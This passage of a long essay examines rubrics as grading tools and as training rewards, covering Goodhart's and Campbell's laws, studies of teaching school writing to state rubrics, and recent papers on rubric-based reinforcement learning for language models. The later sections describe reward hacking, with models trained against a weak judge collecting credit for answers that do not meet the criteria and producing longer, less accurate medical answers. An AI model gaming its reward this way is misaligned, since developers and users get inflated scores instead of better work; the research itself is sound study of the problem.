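The criterion is useful for grading, whichever kind of indicator it is, as long as no one is aiming at it. Scoring finished work requires only that detail and quality tend to occur together, while training requires that adding detail improves the story. This difference is the strongest theoretical reason for separating the two uses, and it holds even if the rubric accurately scores stories by writers who have never seen it.

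The table also shows two limits to the argument. First, in both of the lower rows every story meets the criterion, so it no longer distinguishes strong stories from weak ones, but in the last row the stories have improved. A criterion's loss of value as a measure therefore doesn't prove that the training failed. Second, the stories don't get worse in any row. To conclude that rubrics make stories mediocre, Zou and Xu also need to show that meeting the criterion can harm a story. It may well do so, because a thousand-word story has limited room, and a smell in every paragraph can spoil a scene that worked because it was bare.

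Judging by the same numbers, it matters how a developer uses the criterion. An editor who keeps only the 44 stories with vivid detail gets a batch in which 73 percent are strong, without anyone changing a sentence. Choosing training examples with a rubric can work the same way, even if every criterion is only a symptom of strong writing, as long as no one wrote the drafts to suit the rubric. The advantage disappears once a writer learns to produce the symptom without the strength it usually indicates.

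A designer who confuses the two kinds of indicator can also damage a rubric when trimming it. Symptoms of the same quality should tend to appear together, so a symptom that doesn't correlate with the others is suspect. But components needn't appear together, just as divorce and changing jobs needn't. If a designer drops "the character's outlook has changed" because it doesn't correlate with the other criteria, the rubric may lose a part of quality that no other criterion covers.

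The criterion makes all hundred stories alike in that they now contain vivid detail, but one can describe the smell of diesel, another burnt sugar and a third wet wool. The theory of indicators does not imply that writers will converge on the same smell.

Grading finished stories can't settle whether detail is a symptom or a component, because both produce the same pattern. Someone has to change the detail and see what happens. Messick suggests a similar check for creativity measures, comparing what people create when they direct their own work with what they create under direction. If freedom does make people more creative, a valid measure should show it. But if the people under direction could see the rubric, rubric scores would be a poor basis for comparison, because seeing it would be enough to raise their scores. Readers would have to judge the work by a standard that neither group was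 aiming at.

### Campbell's law, Goodhart's law and washback

Economists and social scientists noticed the same problem in public policy. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart stated in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), holds that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. He had in mind central banks that tried to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

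The 73 percent in the table is a regularity of this kind, and it collapses when everyone adds detail. Goodhart's law therefore predicts that a rubric will become less informative after training, but not that the writing will get worse.

Campbell's law does include that second claim. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more the number will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In schools, he said, achievement tests may be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but once the scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose their value and distort education as well. Zou and Xu want to make a very similar point about rubrics, and Campbell would have been a better source to cite than Messick.

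Both laws describe what tends to happen, based on experience. Neither gives a rate, so a developer can't use them to work out how much training on a rubric is too much, or whether one rubric will hold up better than another.

In *Measuring Up* (2008), Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, uses the term "score inflation" for gains on a test that are larger than the gains in what the test is meant to measure. An early sign came in 1987, when John Cannell, a pediatrician in West Virginia, was surprised to read that students in his state were above the national average. He contacted the other states and found that almost all of them reported the same thing. Robert Linn and two colleagues largely confirmed this in 1990 with more rigorous methods. Almost every state could be above the "national average" because that average came from an earlier sample of students. Some of the gain since then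 could have been real, but teachers had also had years to get to know the tests.

Messick's account of validity classes cases like this as construct-irrelevant variance. His example is a sight-reading test in which some musicians already know the piece. Their scores are too high, because the test is meant to measure how well they play music they have never seen. A writer who has practised the five ferry criteria is in a similar position if the score is meant to measure how well the writer tells stories in general.

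In language teaching, the usual word for a test's effect on teaching is "washback". It can be good, as when a spoken exam gets a class talking, or bad, as when a grammar quiz keeps students silent. In *Does Washback Exist?* (1993), Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall complained that people asserted such effects far more often than they looked for them in classrooms.

### Tests worth teaching to

If teachers will teach to any test that counts, one response is to write a test worth teaching to. John Frederiksen and Allan Collins proposed this in *A Systems Approach to Educational Testing* (1989), where they called a test "systemically valid" if it leads schools to change their teaching in ways that build the skill it is meant to measure. Such a test should have students do the real task and cover the whole skill. It should also make the grounds for judgment clear to everyone, with scored examples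 to study, which would mean giving students the ferry rubric from the start.

This is a serious objection to any blanket rule against aiming at rubrics. If the criteria are components of good work and together cover most of it, someone who aims at them is learning to do good work. Messick accepted that performance assessments might benefit teaching in this way, but he wanted evidence that the benefit was real and the harms were small.

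In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue that rubrics written by human experts are effective as rewards for language models, and more valid as tests than those a program can mark by counting words or looking for forbidden letters. A model can pass some program-marked tests by writing nonsense that avoids commas and the letter "c". A rubric that covers meaning represents more of the construct. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data, so they have an interest in the answer.

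They don't think every rubric is good enough. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. If the rubric is used only for grading, this mistake spoils one score, but if it's used as a reward, it teaches the model to ignore context in general. Their rubric writers therefore write down what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria.

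They also test each criterion on the language model that will act as judge. They edit an answer so that the correct verdict changes, then check that the judge's verdict changes too. A criterion requiring a poem to avoid alliteration failed this test because the judge marked "his heart" as a violation.

Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 prompts with such rubrics. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and it gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two tests of instruction following that it had not trained on. By Gulliksen's standard, this is good evidence that the coaching improved more than test-taking. However, those two tests also use rubrics, so part of the gain could be a general skill at satisfying checklists. A separate experiment is more convincing on this point. It used rubrics to reward an AI agent for office work in a simulated company,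 and the agent improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of using software tools, where success depends more on what an agent does than on how its answer reads.

The distinction between symptoms and components helps explain these results. If a user asks for a schedule with no meetings before ten, that criterion is by definition a component of a good schedule, and a model that aims at it is doing what the user asked. Most of the training prompts were practical, with 39 percent in business writing and 22 percent in scheduling. Only 6 percent were creative writing, where it's much less clear that satisfying a criterion is part of what makes a piece good. The results are strong evidence against the idea that rubrics always make bad targets, but they provide little evidence about fiction.

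### Checking a rubric before anyone uses it

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that how well a rubric measures is related to how well it works as a training target, so a developer may be able to learn something about training by inspecting the rubric. The paper applies methods from educational measurement to rubrics for AI agents before any agent has trained on them.

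One of these methods is a content validity ratio that Charles Lawshe, a psychologist, devised in 1975. A panel of N experts decides whether each criterion is essential to the task. If n of them say yes, the criterion's ratio is:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Aich and colleagues used panels of five simulated experts, each a persona that a language model adopted. On a panel of that size, a criterion scores 0.6 if four experts call it essential and −0.2 if only two do.

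They then deliberately damaged 60 rubrics written by human experts in eight ways, such as deleting criteria, duplicating them or making them too rigid. Making criteria "hackable", so that an answer could satisfy them without doing the task well, lowered the panel's ratings the most, with a very large effect size of 2.83 standard deviations. So some weaknesses that a model could exploit in training are visible in the text of the rubric, and they resemble the irrelevant criteria that measurement theorists already warn about. This fits Messick's view better than the view that the two uses are cleanly separate.

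The undamaged rubrics had problems too. In 10 of the 48 for which Aich and colleagues report the comparison, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. They also calculate how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. Suppose a panel considered the first three ferry criteria essential. A story in which nothing changes for Marta would lose 2 points out of 10 and keep 0.8 of the score. A teacher reading the story would notice the problem at once and could ignore the score, but training uses only the score, so it would reward that story nearly as much as one that meets every criterion.

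The rubrics in this study came from professional assignments and command-line computing, and none of the experiments trained a model to see which weaknesses it would find. For fiction, a panel would also have to agree on what is essential. Cronbach and Meehl warned that evidence for a measure can't persuade people who mean different things by the construct. A panel of novelists might well split over whether a story needs an obstacle, and a low ratio would reflect their disagreement about fiction as much as any flaw in the rubric.

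## What happened when school writing was taught to a rubric

By the early 2000s, 48 of the 50 American states tested pupils' writing. Teachers could read the scoring guides, which included sample essays at different scores, and many taught to them. George Hillocks, an English professor at the University of Chicago, studied the effect on lessons in Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas, and published the findings in *The Testing Trap* (2002). His shorter account, *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (2003), describes interviews with more than 350 people, including teachers and administrators in six districts of each state. The research team also read the scoring guides and the materials teachers used to prepare their classes.

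### The five-paragraph essay

Most of the teachers in Illinois and Texas relied on a formula, usually the five-paragraph essay. As Education Week (2001) describes it, the first paragraph introduces the topic, the next three each cover one theme, and the last sums up. Formulaic teaching was far less common in states with a different kind of test.

| State | What pupils wrote | Teachers relying on a formula |
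|---|---|---|
| Illinois | An essay on an unseen topic, in 40 minutes | 72% |
| Texas | An essay on an unseen topic, in most of a school day | Nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | A portfolio on topics they chose, over a year or more | 6% |
| New York | Four essays, three of them about texts supplied with the test | 5% |

Texas teachers told the researchers that "elaboration" was the most important criterion. The state's guide defined this as developing ideas clearly, logically and with specific details. Hillocks accepted the definition but criticised the guide's examples. One prompt asked whether teenagers should have to do a year of unpaid community service after high school. In a paragraph that the guide called "fully elaborated", a pupil objected that graduates would forget their schoolwork and needed to earn money, and mentioned paying $350 a month for a Nissan 280 ZX. Hillocks counted five supporting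 claims in the paragraph and found evidence for only one.

In Texas, an essay that received the top score contradicted itself. The pupil argued that a three-month summer is too short for anyone to forget what they learned, but the evidence was how easily the pupil forgets things over the summer. In its commentary, the state praised the essay for "convincing evidence". Teachers concluded that adding material of any kind raised the score. One supervisor walked around during the test urging pupils to write more, which was illegal.

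A sensibly worded criterion can still set a poor target, because pupils and teachers aim at what scorers accept. Hillocks's samples are good evidence that mediocre essays could earn high scores, but weaker evidence that the test made pupils write worse, because he doesn't compare them with essays written before the test was introduced.

The evidence on uniformity is indirect, because the percentages describe what teachers said they taught, and two essays can share an outline and differ in everything else. Tim Newfields, reviewing the book in a language-testing newsletter (Shiken's *Book Review*, 2006), says Hillocks blamed the Illinois test for a "homogenization of writing". Newfields also complains that the book gives percentages without sample sizes. The total in the shorter account averages about 70 people per state, some of them administrators, so the gap between Illinois and Texas may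 not mean much, but the gap between those two states and the other two is too large to dismiss.

The Texas definition of elaboration doesn't require five paragraphs. Teachers probably settled on that form because it looks organized and works for any topic. One third-grade teacher taught pupils to build their three middle paragraphs on the words "first, next, last" and told the researchers, "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" Staff at an elementary school in the same district considered starting in kindergarten, by teaching children to say they had three reasons for something. A rubric can therefore lead to uniform work without requiring it, if many people find the same safe way to satisfy the rubric.

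Other schools put the formula into the rubric itself. In a University of Pittsburgh newsletter, DeMartino describes following a group of pupils through four years at an urban high school. Teachers' rubrics and prompts repeatedly specified an introduction, three pieces of evidence or body paragraphs, and a conclusion, and the pupils produced the uniform writing that these instructions required.

### Stakes, sample essays and drilling

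Rubrics alone can't explain the differences between states, because Kentucky and New York had scoring criteria too. Many critics blamed the tests. Newkirk (2000), for example, wrote that state testing was pulling teachers toward "prompt-and-rubric teaching". High stakes aren't the whole explanation either, because Hillocks describes the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, and the formula was more common in Illinois. But teachers in both states were under pressure to raise scores, so low official stakes didn't leave Illinois teachers free to ignore the test.

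In a later review, *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003*, Hillocks also blames severe time limits and topics that may not interest pupils. The 40-minute limit may well have mattered in Illinois, but Texas pupils had most of a day. In both states, no one could prepare for the topic, pupils were given no facts to work with, and sample essays earned top scores with little or no evidence. A pupil who knows nothing about compulsory service needs an essay form that doesn't require knowledge of the subject. New York gave pupils information about the topic, and few teachers there taught the formula.

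New York largely avoided the formula, but its students' essays could still be mediocre. According to Newfields, Hillocks also found that the "in depth analysis" New York claimed to reward was often a restatement of facts from the supplied texts.

Hillocks's study shows that the combination of rubric, sample essays, drilling and choice of topics produced formulaic teaching in two states, and that a test with a scoring guide doesn't have to have that effect. The states are too few, and differ in too many ways, for anyone to work out how much each part contributed.

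### What a fixed list misses

Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, traced part of the problem to the need for consistent scores, which states want so they can compare and rank schools. Scorers agree more easily about spelling and organization than about whether an essay is worth reading, so test designers have a reason to favor the first two. A rubric chosen this way would be too narrow even if no pupil ever saw it. Kohn reports that Mabry also cited research in which essays that followed the rubric tended to score higher but were "vacuous". Zou and Xu say something similar about fiction.

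Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning*, made a related complaint about older students. The study covered advanced courses in schools and colleges, workplace training and adult education. Clear criteria let teachers coach students, set practice tasks and give feedback on work in progress to raise achievement. But the same clarity encouraged students to treat meeting the criteria as the whole point, until "criteria compliance" replaced learning. Torrance's complaint was about what students learned, so it would apply even if their work had improved by any reasonable standard.

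*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) gives the fullest account of what criteria miss in a particular piece. Its author, D. Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on university assessment, talked with university teachers about marking and found that their overall judgment often disagreed with the rubric. A marker might find one piece brilliant though it wasn't outstanding on every criterion, and another mediocre though it scored well on all of them. Sometimes the marker couldn't say why, and sometimes the reason was a specific quality that wasn't on the list given to students. A marker who follows the rules strictly has to ignore that quality, even if it determines how good the piece is.

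Suppose the sentences in Marta's story get shorter as the fog thickens, until they are fragments of three or four words. A reader might think this the best thing in the story. No teacher would have put it on the rubric in advance, because it would be bad advice for most stories. If the teacher added it afterwards, everyone in next year's class would hand in a story that trails off into fragments.

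Longer lists help only up to a point. Sadler notes that published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection assembled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words. Under Sadler's strict test, a list is sufficient only if no one can find an outstanding piece that falls short on some criterion, or a piece that is strong on every criterion but not good. The ferry rubric would fail the first part if someone found even one great story without dialogue. Zou and Xu's 31 dutiful mystery stories suggest how a list could fail the second.

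Sadler doesn't claim that holistic marking is reliable. Markers can underrate an essay that follows a run of excellent ones, and what they know of a student can sway them. They also often grow more lenient or severe as they work through a pile. Marking on separate criteria probably has some of the same faults, and no independent measure of an essay's quality exists to show which method is more accurate.

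When a rubric total differs from the grade they think the work deserves, many markers adjust the scores on the criteria until the two match. *Revitalising rubrics*, by Campbell and Bokhove, cites a 2011 study by Bloxham and colleagues in which assessors tended to judge a piece as a whole and turn to the criteria afterwards. So some marking by rubric is really holistic judgment, and a student who did something brilliant that wasn't on the list might still have got a good grade.

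### The case for rubrics

The education researchers Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson checked how well critics of rubrics had supported their claims in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (2020). They collected 93 passages of criticism from 27 publications and concluded that, with a few exceptions, the evidence was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed that teachers use rubrics only for final grades or high-stakes tests.

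According to Campbell and Bokhove's summary of the review, Panadero and Jonsson blame narrow teaching on high stakes and say it is less of a problem when students use rubrics to improve work in progress. They answer the charge of criteria compliance by citing studies in which students used rubrics to understand what teachers expected, keep track of their own learning and perform better. They regard Sadler's evidence as mainly anecdotal.

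They are right about the evidence, but this doesn't answer every criticism. Sadler's conversations can't show how often a rubric misjudges a piece, but a single good counterexample is enough to show that lists are incomplete. Blaming high stakes is more plausible for Texas than for Illinois. And if a study measures performance with the same rubric the students had in front of them, a higher score may reflect the compliance that critics complain about.

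The review also covers a complaint that rubrics reduce the variability of scores, which is a different matter from uniform writing.

The evidence that rubrics help students is better, though uneven. *Effects of rubrics on academic performance, self-regulated learning, and self-efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results of many studies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on academic performance ran from 0.31 to 0.83 standard deviations. Students' improvement over time, estimated separately from 12 studies, averaged 0.38, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.75. The average effect on self-regulated learning, meaning how well students plan and monitor their own work, was 0.23 across five studies, but the interval included zero.

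Campbell and Bokhove report that a 2013 review by Panadero and Jonsson pointed to lower anxiety and greater self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to do a task. The later estimate for self-efficacy is too uncertain to settle whether it improves, because it draws on only three studies and its interval runs from −0.81 to 0.91, which allows for a large harm as well as a large benefit. In an experiment by Panadero, Alonso-Tapia and Reche, 69 trainee teachers designed multimedia material with a rubric, a script or neither. The rubric reduced some self-defeating ways of managing the work but had no significant effect on performance or self-efficacy. *Feedback and year level effects on university students' self-efficacy and emotions* (Panadero, García-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) compared rubrics with instructors' feedback among 126 university students and reports a positive impact from rubrics.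 These findings don't suggest that rubrics generally make students anxious, but they leave open whether calmer students take more risks in their writing.

### Writers with and without a rubric

*The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (Heidi Goodrich Andrade, 2001) reports the most useful experiment for judging Zou and Xu's claim, because it compared pupils who got a rubric with pupils who didn't, and two of its assignments called for stories. The pupils were 242 eighth-graders in nine classes at two middle schools in Southern California. Over a school year they wrote three essays, about a month apart, each in two drafts. Teachers gave some classes a rubric before the first draft and spent less than 40 minutes introducing it.

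The rubric made no measurable difference on the first essay, which was persuasive. On the second, an account of a real or imagined journey, pupils with the rubric scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale, but this comparison included only 37 pupils, 11 of them without the rubric. The third essay was either historical fiction or an account of a personal challenge, depending on the school, and the rubric had no overall effect on scores. Girls with the rubric scored 0.31 points lower than girls without it, although the evidence that the rubric affected girls and boys differently fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). Teachers said the third assignment had clashed with graduation requirements.

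Goodrich Andrade and three assistants scored the essays with versions of the same rubrics, so pupils who had seen one knew what would earn points. The journey rubric gave its highest marks for dialogue and for a general lesson drawn from the trip. Its highest level also required at least five paragraphs. Pupils who had the rubric tended to include dialogue and a lesson, but not always well. Some of the dialogue was only a father threatening to turn the car around, and the lessons often looked like afterthoughts.

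These essays look much like "checklist-style" writing. Goodrich Andrade more kindly suggested that pupils were learning about writing by trying to meet the criteria. For thirteen-year-olds, these could both be true, since a first attempt at dialogue is usually clumsy, but a pupil who never tries it won't get better. The study didn't follow the pupils long enough to show whether they later used dialogue well or just kept adding morals.

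It also didn't measure originality or compare the essays with one another, and the 2023 meta-analysis didn't pool results on either outcome. A simple check would have been to count how many of the journey essays in each group ended with a stated lesson. Without such counts, the experiments provide some evidence about whether rubrics improve writing but almost none about whether they make it more uniform.

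The rubric did change what pupils thought good writing was. On a questionnaire at the end of the study, pupils at one school who had used the rubrics mentioned word choice 20 times and voice eight times. Pupils there who hadn't used them mentioned neither, and tended to name things like spelling and neatness. Goodrich Andrade concluded that handing out a rubric teaches pupils the criteria, but that pupils need more help to use them in an essay.

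Hillocks describes what happened when ninth-graders at a high school near Chicago got more help, spending five or six weeks learning to argue from evidence. For tests at the start and end of the year, they got crime and accident statistics, along with statements from people in a fictional dispute over security. The scoring guide, which Hillocks wrote, concentrated on evidence, reasoning and replies to objections. Scores rose by more than 1.2 standard deviations. One pupil pointed out that vandalism cases had risen from 17 to 48 and that crime was growing faster than enrolment. Part of the gain may have come from getting older and from other lessons. Still, Hillocks, a severe critic of state rubrics, got good results by teaching pupils to meet different criteria.

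In a more recent experiment, *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) put a language model in the teacher's place and had 48 people revise a piece of writing. Some used an interactive rubric that explained each score and suggested edits, some had a rubric they could only read, and some got ordinary written feedback from a model. The interactive rubric raised scores the most, and its users found it the most helpful. Language models awarded the scores, after being checked against human experts. Two of the three groups had a rubric, so the result mostly reflects the effect of interaction and explanation. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the model's suggested edits, and quality scores wouldn't show whether people who accepted edits from the same model ended up sounding alike.

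### Pupils and language models

A model in training, like a Texas pupil, is rewarded for what the judge accepts as meeting the criteria. Qualities outside the list earn nothing unless they help with something on it. If a judge accepts a detail about a car payment as elaboration, both the pupil and the model have a reason to add such details. The formula also spread without anyone requiring it, and something similar could happen in model training whenever one safe approach works on many prompts.

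But pupils also write for other readers and other reasons. A pupil who writes five hollow paragraphs for a state test can write a funny letter to a friend the same evening, and Hillocks's study doesn't show that pupils lost this ability. A model brings earlier habits to rubric training and can respond differently to different requests, but reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters that produce its other writing. A model may also practice far more, answering thousands of prompts several times each, while Goodrich Andrade's pupils wrote three essays in a year.

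A pupil can also ask what a criterion is for. If the teacher explains that dialogue should reveal something about the father, the pupil may cut the line about turning the car around. In reinforcement learning, the model may get only a number, so it can infer the criterion's purpose only from what it already knows. There may also be no marker who quietly raises a score because the story is wonderful.

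Uniformity also depends on the number of writers. A hundred pupils who follow the same outline still write, to some extent, about their own families, summers and cars, but one model answering one prompt a hundred times has no such differences to include.

A state applied the same broad criteria to every pupil's essay, which made a single formula worth drilling. Developers training models now often write a new rubric for each prompt, and a formula that satisfies one rubric may fail the next. This makes models less likely to learn a single formula, but the benefit is smaller if the rubrics keep including the same criteria, such as a clear desire, an obstacle and a change by the end.

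## How a checklist becomes a reward, and what that reward pays for

Two recent studies found that training language models on rubric rewards can make their medical answers worse. One of them, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, also tested writing and found that the same method greatly improved it.

Developers usually calculate the reward as a weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / W

The rubric has m criteria, and criterion i has weight wᵢ. The judge's verdict, sᵢ, is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion can describe a fault and have a negative weight, so an answer with that fault loses points. W is the sum of the positive weights.

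Suppose the student has added the exchange with the harbour clerk, and Marta's story now meets all five ferry criteria, for 10 points. A developer adds a sixth criterion, "the narrator states the moral", with a weight of −2. The story closes with a remark that all things must pass, so the judge marks this criterion as met. The sum is 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 8 and W is 10, so the reward is 0.8.

The training program then compares that reward with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, give the usual formula:

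advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. In the earlier example of 16 ferry stories, the ten that scored 1.0 get an advantage of 0.77, and the six that scored 0.9 because they lacked dialogue get −1.29. If dialogue were worth half the rubric, those six would score 0.5, but their advantage would still be −1.29, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. A minor criterion can therefore matter as much as a major one when it is the only criterion on which the answers' scores differ.

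### How easy points make up for a missed one

When a rubric adds up scores, points from one criterion can make up for points lost on another, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. For example, a rubric might give five criteria equal weight in scoring two versions of Marta's story, even though the ending matters most. In story A, Marta smells the diesel, feels the cold rail and has a sharp exchange with the clerk, but at the end she wins the lottery and buys the ferry. Story B has no dialogue and describes only what Marta sees, but at the end she turns back in the fog and gives up her keys.

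| Criterion | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| The ending follows from what Marta has done | No | Yes |
| Marta wants something specific | Yes | Yes |
| Something stands in her way | Yes | Yes |
| The story draws on two senses besides sight | Yes | No |
| A line of dialogue reveals something new | Yes | No |
| **Reward as a plain sum** | **0.8** | **0.6** |
| **Reward with the criteria in two groups** | **0.4** | **0.6** |

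The last row uses conjunctive grouping, in which a group of criteria earns its points only if all of them hold. The first three criteria form one group, worth 0.6, and the last two form another, worth 0.4. Story A loses all of the first group's points because of its ending, and the diesel and the dialogue can no longer make up for the loss.

The scores depend on how the developer groups the criteria. If the ending shared a group with the senses and the dialogue, both stories would score 0.4. A developer could also keep the plain sum and triple the weight of the ending, which would give story A 0.57 and story B 0.71. So weights can solve the problem when someone knows how much each criterion matters. Compensation is a separate fault from the lost interactions that Zou and Xu object to, because it would occur even if no criterion affected another.

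### Paying for the measurable part of a job

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and a bonus for one of them changes how much effort goes to the others. The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up activities such as "promoting curiosity and creative thinking" to drill the basic skills on the test.

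Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills but not the teaching of higher-order thinking. If the teacher is indifferent to risk and does some of each kind of teaching, the best bonus rate for basic skills is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is how much the school gains from a little more effort on teaching basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking. C₁₂ is how much harder each kind of teaching becomes when the teacher does more of the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the teaching of thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it.

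If teaching basic skills and teaching thinking compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive. With B₁ and B₂ both equal to 1 and a ratio of 0.6, the best rate is 0.4, well below the value of the basic skills. If lessons in basic skills instead make thinking easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative, and a ratio of −0.3 gives a best rate of 1.3.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it is best to pay a building contractor no bonus when the work is worthless without some quality that the customer can't measure, such as attention to detail. A bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. On a fixed fee, a contractor who is content to do a certain amount of work will divide it between speed and quality as the customer asks.

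A rubric measures only some of the qualities that make a story good. Whether rewarding those qualities harms the others depends on whether the two compete. With a limit of a thousand words, a writer may have to cut a good description to make room for dialogue that the rubric rewards. But if the rubric rewards a clear obstacle, a writer who has worked out exactly what stands in the main character's way may also find the setting easier to describe.

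Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. Its behavior partly follows the reward and partly follows what the developer really wants, and λ is the reward's share of the influence. A quality has a true weight, w, and if the reward covers it, a reward weight, r. The system then acts as if the quality's weight were:

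- λr + (1 − λ)w if the reward covers it
- (1 − λ)w if the reward doesn't

They prove that the system puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the developer would choose. For example, suppose plot and prose matter equally, the reward covers only plot, λ is one half, and every w and r is 1. The system then acts as if plot had a weight of 1 and prose 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, it spends 80 percent of its effort on plot and 20 percent on prose, and total quality is about 5 percent lower than with an even split.

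The proof compares the system with an ideal one, not with the same system before training. A model that wrote badly before training could improve in both plot and prose and still fall short of the ideal, so the theorem doesn't establish that rubric training makes writing worse. The assumption of a fixed budget also fits a language model only loosely. A teacher who spends an hour on drill can't use that hour for anything else, but a model can often meet one more criterion by adding a paragraph, which gives the reader more to read.

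### Credit that a better judge would refuse

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looks for two causes: a judge that misapplies the rubric, and a rubric that leaves out something important.

The researchers, at the AI data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from Li and colleagues' collection. In each field, they trained one copy of the model using verdicts from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another using verdicts from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the verdicts but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83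 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and calculated the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so by the end most of the new credit was for responses that didn't meet the criteria. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

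Using a bigger model didn't solve the problem. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points. On HealthBench, an outside check on the medical models, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36 percent, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35 percent, it treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it, and in 29 percent it accepted something that was only related. Giving full credit for a partial match might mean awarding a story the point for dialogue when a harbour clerk only says good morning. The weak judge made about seven times as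 many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Training with a better judge did not solve the problem. When the panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubric, it chose the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel chose the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, it rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall (1.02). The trained model's answers were almost three times as long as before training.

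These ratings also relied partly on a rubric, because the instructions named five qualities to score, including conciseness. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims rather than their rate, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same error rate. This probably exaggerates the decline, though a patient is still worse off reading five false claims than two.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged long answers. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria that required the answer to be correct or to avoid a fault. Measured by weight, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance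 criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

They suggest that people can list what an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it can go wrong. The five original ferry criteria have the same bias, since each requires something to be in the story. An editor could name plenty of ways to spoil the story, such as a sentimental last line, but it wouldn't lose a point for any of them.

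This explanation rests on correlations, because the study did not include a second model trained on rubrics with more penalties to test whether its answers stayed short and accurate. Each combination of field and judge also had only one training run, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

### Learning to write as if the rubric were in the prompt

A model in this kind of training never sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a way to check whether it comes to write as though it did, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the prompt and had the model write ten answers. They then calculated how probable those same answers were for the model with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

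gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Both averages are per token. If an answer averages −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The average gap over many answers is normally negative, because the model wrote them with the rubric's help. A gap closer to zero means the model would be more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

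The gap kept closing until the end of training under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it stopped closing or widened again partway through, around when the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those would have trained for too long. Across the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Longer answers don't explain the result, because length grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stalled.

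Reward training therefore has some of the effect of showing the model the rubric, except that the model has to infer what is on it, and doesn't do this very well. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the medical rubric was in its prompt, compared with 0.25 without it. When the rubric wasn't in the prompt, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38.

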